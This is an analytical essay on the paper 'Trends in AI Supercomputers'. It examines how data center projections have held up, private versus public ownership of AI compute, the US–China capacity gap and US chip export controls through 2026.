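Some sites have already fallen behind Epoch's June forecasts. Epoch expected Cedar Rapids to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November 2026, but at the end of that month it was smaller than the fifth-largest site, which had 769,000. Prometheus had 770,000, while Epoch had forecast 1 million for October. Abilene reached its forecast of 1 million on time.

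To reach 9 GW by June 2030, the record would have to grow by about 1.6x a year from the 1.7 GW of Colossus 2, or 1.7x from the early November figures. Both rates are below the historical trend. But if Fairwater Wisconsin leads with 2.7 GW in mid-2028, growth would have to speed up to 1.8x a year for the last two years. None of the sites in Epoch's November ranking would be large enough, but a site for 2030 doesn't need to have broken ground yet.

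### Campuses of 5 GW or more

Companies have announced campuses close to the projected size, but announcing a campus is only a first step toward getting permits, building it and running it. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all proposed data centers above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power. It therefore expects about 25% of the planned power to come into use. That may be too low, because the calculation leaves out the power used by sites that open at less than full size.

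Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026. It is the only one of these campuses that would exceed 9 GW on its own. Epoch's November ranking of sites under construction included none planned to exceed 2.3 GW of IT power, so most of the 10 GW was still only planned. In the United Arab Emirates, builders have broken ground on a 1 GW Stargate site within a planned 5 GW campus, according to Epoch AI's older dataset.

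Colossus 3, which SpaceX wants to build near Willcox, Arizona, is at an earlier stage. The company has requested up to 6 GW, and the county planning commission will vote on December 9, 2026. County staff recommend approval with 13 conditions, although they describe the more than 1,000 public comments as overwhelmingly opposed (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). SpaceX would build in four stages, and none could connect to power until two local electricity cooperatives confirmed the supply, so approval alone would not secure the 6 GW.

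Most of the power would have to come from new plants. SpaceX says the neighboring power station would grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, says the campus would need close to 20% of the state's present generating capacity (Davis 2026, *Mayes says SpaceX data center could put Arizona's energy supply at risk*). Mayes has asked the county to wait for state and federal reviews. The state's utility regulator must also approve the supply agreements. Voltgrid News, citing the local broadcaster KJZZ, says gas turbines would power the site until the cooperative could, but it found no confirmation from SpaceX.

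The stated cost of about $50 billion also looks too low for a finished 6 GW site, which would cost about $180 billion under Epoch's model. That is close to the model's estimate for the buildings and utility works alone, so the $50 billion may leave out the chips or cover only the first stages. To keep pace with the paper's table, Colossus 3 would need all 6 GW by about the end of 2029, three years after the vote. At 6 GW, it would still be a third short of the 9 GW projected for June 2030.

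## Ownership, location and the policy conclusions

In 2019 the largest AI supercomputers were government machines such as Summit, built for research in many scientific fields. By 2025 the largest belonged to companies, most of them American. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* draws its policy conclusions from these changes.

### From public laboratories to companies

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* counts a system as private if a company owns it and as public if a government or university does. It counts joint projects as mixed, along with private projects for which a government paid more than a quarter of the cost. The private share of the 16-bit performance in the dataset rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

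The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7x a year, against 1.9x for the leading public ones. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.022). Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about eight. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the largest known public system and has 22% of the performance of Colossus. It cost about $600 million, and no government project in the dataset cost more.

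Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true company share in 2025 was probably above 80%. The size of the rise since 2019 is less certain, because the dataset may have missed more company systems in some years than in others.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" predicts that academic researchers will lose access to the largest systems. It cites a study by Besiroglu and colleagues, which found that academic institutions' share of large-scale machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. Academics have contributed to progress in AI and have independently checked companies' work.

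*Trends in AI Supercomputers* acknowledges that researchers can rent supercomputers from cloud companies instead of owning them, but argues that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than academics can afford. This is a serious obstacle to training a large model, though less of one to testing a finished model, which takes far fewer chips.

### What governments and outsiders can see

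Companies also disclose less about their research than public laboratories do, so governments may find it harder to follow what AI can do and how much computing capacity their own country has. "Trends in AI Supercomputers" suggests requiring companies to report the performance of their largest AI supercomputers and the full extent of their infrastructure.

The United States briefly had a similar rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and total computing power of clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, half the 16-bit speed of Colossus. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's rules concern models and energy more than the amount of AI hardware. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computation and energy used in training, and a separate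 regulation from the same year requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use.

American export rules now require companies to disclose some data on chips, mostly those abroad. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a company that wants to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China to state how many it has shipped to American customers and to list remote users based in China and several other countries. Since November 2026, overseas data centers that serve companies from countries including China and Russia have also had to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). These disclosures give totals for a product or details of foreign customers, but they don't list the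 largest American sites.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" also recommends that governments gather intelligence on other countries' computing capacity, which could help them verify future international agreements on AI. Private researchers already do some of this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a data center in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch saw the blur of spinning fans on the cooling towers, and in one case cars parked outside, and inferred that buildings there had started operating.

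The number of chips is harder to establish. For Horinger, Epoch combined reported building capacities with a reported rack occupancy of about 76% for the surrounding district. Satellite images could therefore help inspectors find a large undeclared site, but inspectors would need other evidence to check compliance with an agreement that limited what a site may compute.

### Two measures of the American lead

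*Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the American share of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. In early 2019 the shares were about 70% and 20%. China's share reached about 40% at the start of 2022, though the authors are unsure whether that rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

These shares describe where the supercomputers are located. A company can own a system in another country, and customers can use it from a third. China's share would not include the computing power that, according to ABC News, Singapore-based Megaspeed supplies to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia.

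The size of the American lead also depends on the unit of measurement. The last column below converts the paper's 16-bit performance totals into H100 equivalents, using the H100's 16-bit speed.

| Location | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents, as published | H100-equivalents, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10^20 | 850,000 | 919,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10^20 | 110,000 | 192,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10^19 | 50,000 | 57,000 |
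| US lead over China | 4.8x | 7.7x | 4.8x |

(The paper's text says "almost 9 times" for China, which its own figures don't support.)

The published H100-equivalents use the 8-bit conversion. Chips that gain nothing from 8-bit arithmetic, such as Frontier's, count for half as much under this conversion as in a 16-bit comparison. It lowers the American total by about 8% and the Chinese total by 43%, which is what would happen if systems with no 8-bit gain provided about 15% of American performance and 85% of Chinese performance.

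Some Chinese systems use older or weaker chips. But Epoch AI often knows only a Chinese system's total speed, not its chip type, so incomplete data may explain some of the missing 8-bit gain. The 16-bit ratio is safer for comparing hardware in the dataset.

Even that ratio assumes that the dataset covers both countries equally well. The dataset contained 20% of the total 16-bit capacity that the market research firm IDC estimated China had at the end of 2024. If it contains 10–20% of American capacity, the real American lead was between about 5 and 10 times. Colossus alone had slightly more capacity than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined.

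### Why the authors expect the lead to last

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* concludes that the United States will probably keep its lead for at least six more years, until about 2031. The argument starts from American companies' position in cloud computing and AI development. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the cloud market in 2019. American companies helped develop 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch's records and trained 18 of the 25 largest.

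Spending since then supports this premise. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire argues for keeping export controls on China.

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" also assumes that the United States controls the chip supply. American companies design most leading AI chips, and export controls keep China from buying the best chips and the machines for making them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and NVIDIA 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also slower, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of NVIDIA's 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an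 AI chip. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own 2028 supply of usable memory, it would reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's output that year.

The difference is visible at individual sites. In early November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Horinger had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which is 5.5% of the later estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2. It also needs about 2.5 times as much IT power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. One site can't establish a national total, but the estimate is consistent with the production figures.

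"Trends in AI Supercomputers" names three risks to its forecast: a shortage of electricity in the United States, foreign governments' investment in their own infrastructure, and competition from China. American companies have so far eased the power shortage with their own gas plants. The paper argues that most foreign government projects are small and that Washington could withhold chips from any that threatened the American lead.

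Washington has instead made it easier to supply the United Arab Emirates, one of the most ambitious investors. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into a group that qualifies for more license exceptions. Large sites there would lower the share of computing power located in the United States, even where American companies own or use the chips.

### Export controls since January 2025

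Government policy is the paper's least stable premise. The paper cites the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended license requirements for advanced chips to the whole world, with easier terms for close allies. The Commerce Department began to rescind the rule in May 2025, less than a month after the paper appeared (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025), and BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. The formal repeal followed in late 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

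Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this older restriction still applies.

Meanwhile, the US government loosened controls on sales to China itself. In January 2026, it began reviewing license applications for the H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own annual chip production could provide until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch's estimate, those H200s would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

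The January rule makes sales on that scale unlikely. It caps a product's shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers, so NVIDIA would need to have shipped 6 million H200s in the United States. NVIDIA sold about 4.5 million AI chips of all kinds worldwide in 2025.

In November 2026 the government tightened controls again, this time on remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American-owned customers there if the seller reports the transaction. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies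 with sales under way have 90 days to obtain licenses.

If the rule works, Chinese companies will have less access to American chips abroad, which the paper's national shares do not count as Chinese. The rule could also push more training into China. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

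### The case for a narrowing gap

Chinese capacity may be larger than official sales and domestic production suggest. AIAIAI.FYI cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 GW of restricted NVIDIA chips reached China. At Colossus's IT power per chip, 1.5 GW would run about a million H100s, more than Huawei's entire 2026 output. Owners of restricted chips have good reason to hide them, so a dataset built from public announcements would miss many.

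Chinese chips have also improved. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, grew by 24% a year for Chinese chips and 13% for others. They still expected China to stay at least one generation behind, because its factories produced too few working chips and its software was unreliable. More than 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they examined were trained on Western hardware.

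The gap in chip speed has since widened again. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 and expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Part of the increase comes from a change in number format, because the earlier threefold gap compared 16-bit speeds and the 6.75 compares 4-bit speeds, where NVIDIA's recent chips have gained most. Buyers who care more about memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, may see little difference in value. At assumed prices of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

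Chinese memory production should also improve. Epoch expects NVIDIA to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, NVIDIA's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a gap of about 100 times, so with only Chinese-made memory Huawei would still produce about 1% as much computing power as NVIDIA.

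China could use its limited supply of chips more effectively by connecting more of them together. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 chips in one high-speed system, compared with 72 in NVIDIA's. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable values) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs had used only several thousand chips by mid-2025. Training successfully at Meituan's scale would show that China can train large models without American hardware, but it would not increase China's total capacity.

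China's prospects are strongest after 2030. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sees a "very serious chance" that China will then overtake the United States in computing capacity. By then, China might have mastered extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, while power shortages might be holding back American companies. Epoch AI also thinks China's own advanced lithography machines are unlikely to arrive before 2030, so they would have little time to affect the paper's forecast, which runs only to about 2031.
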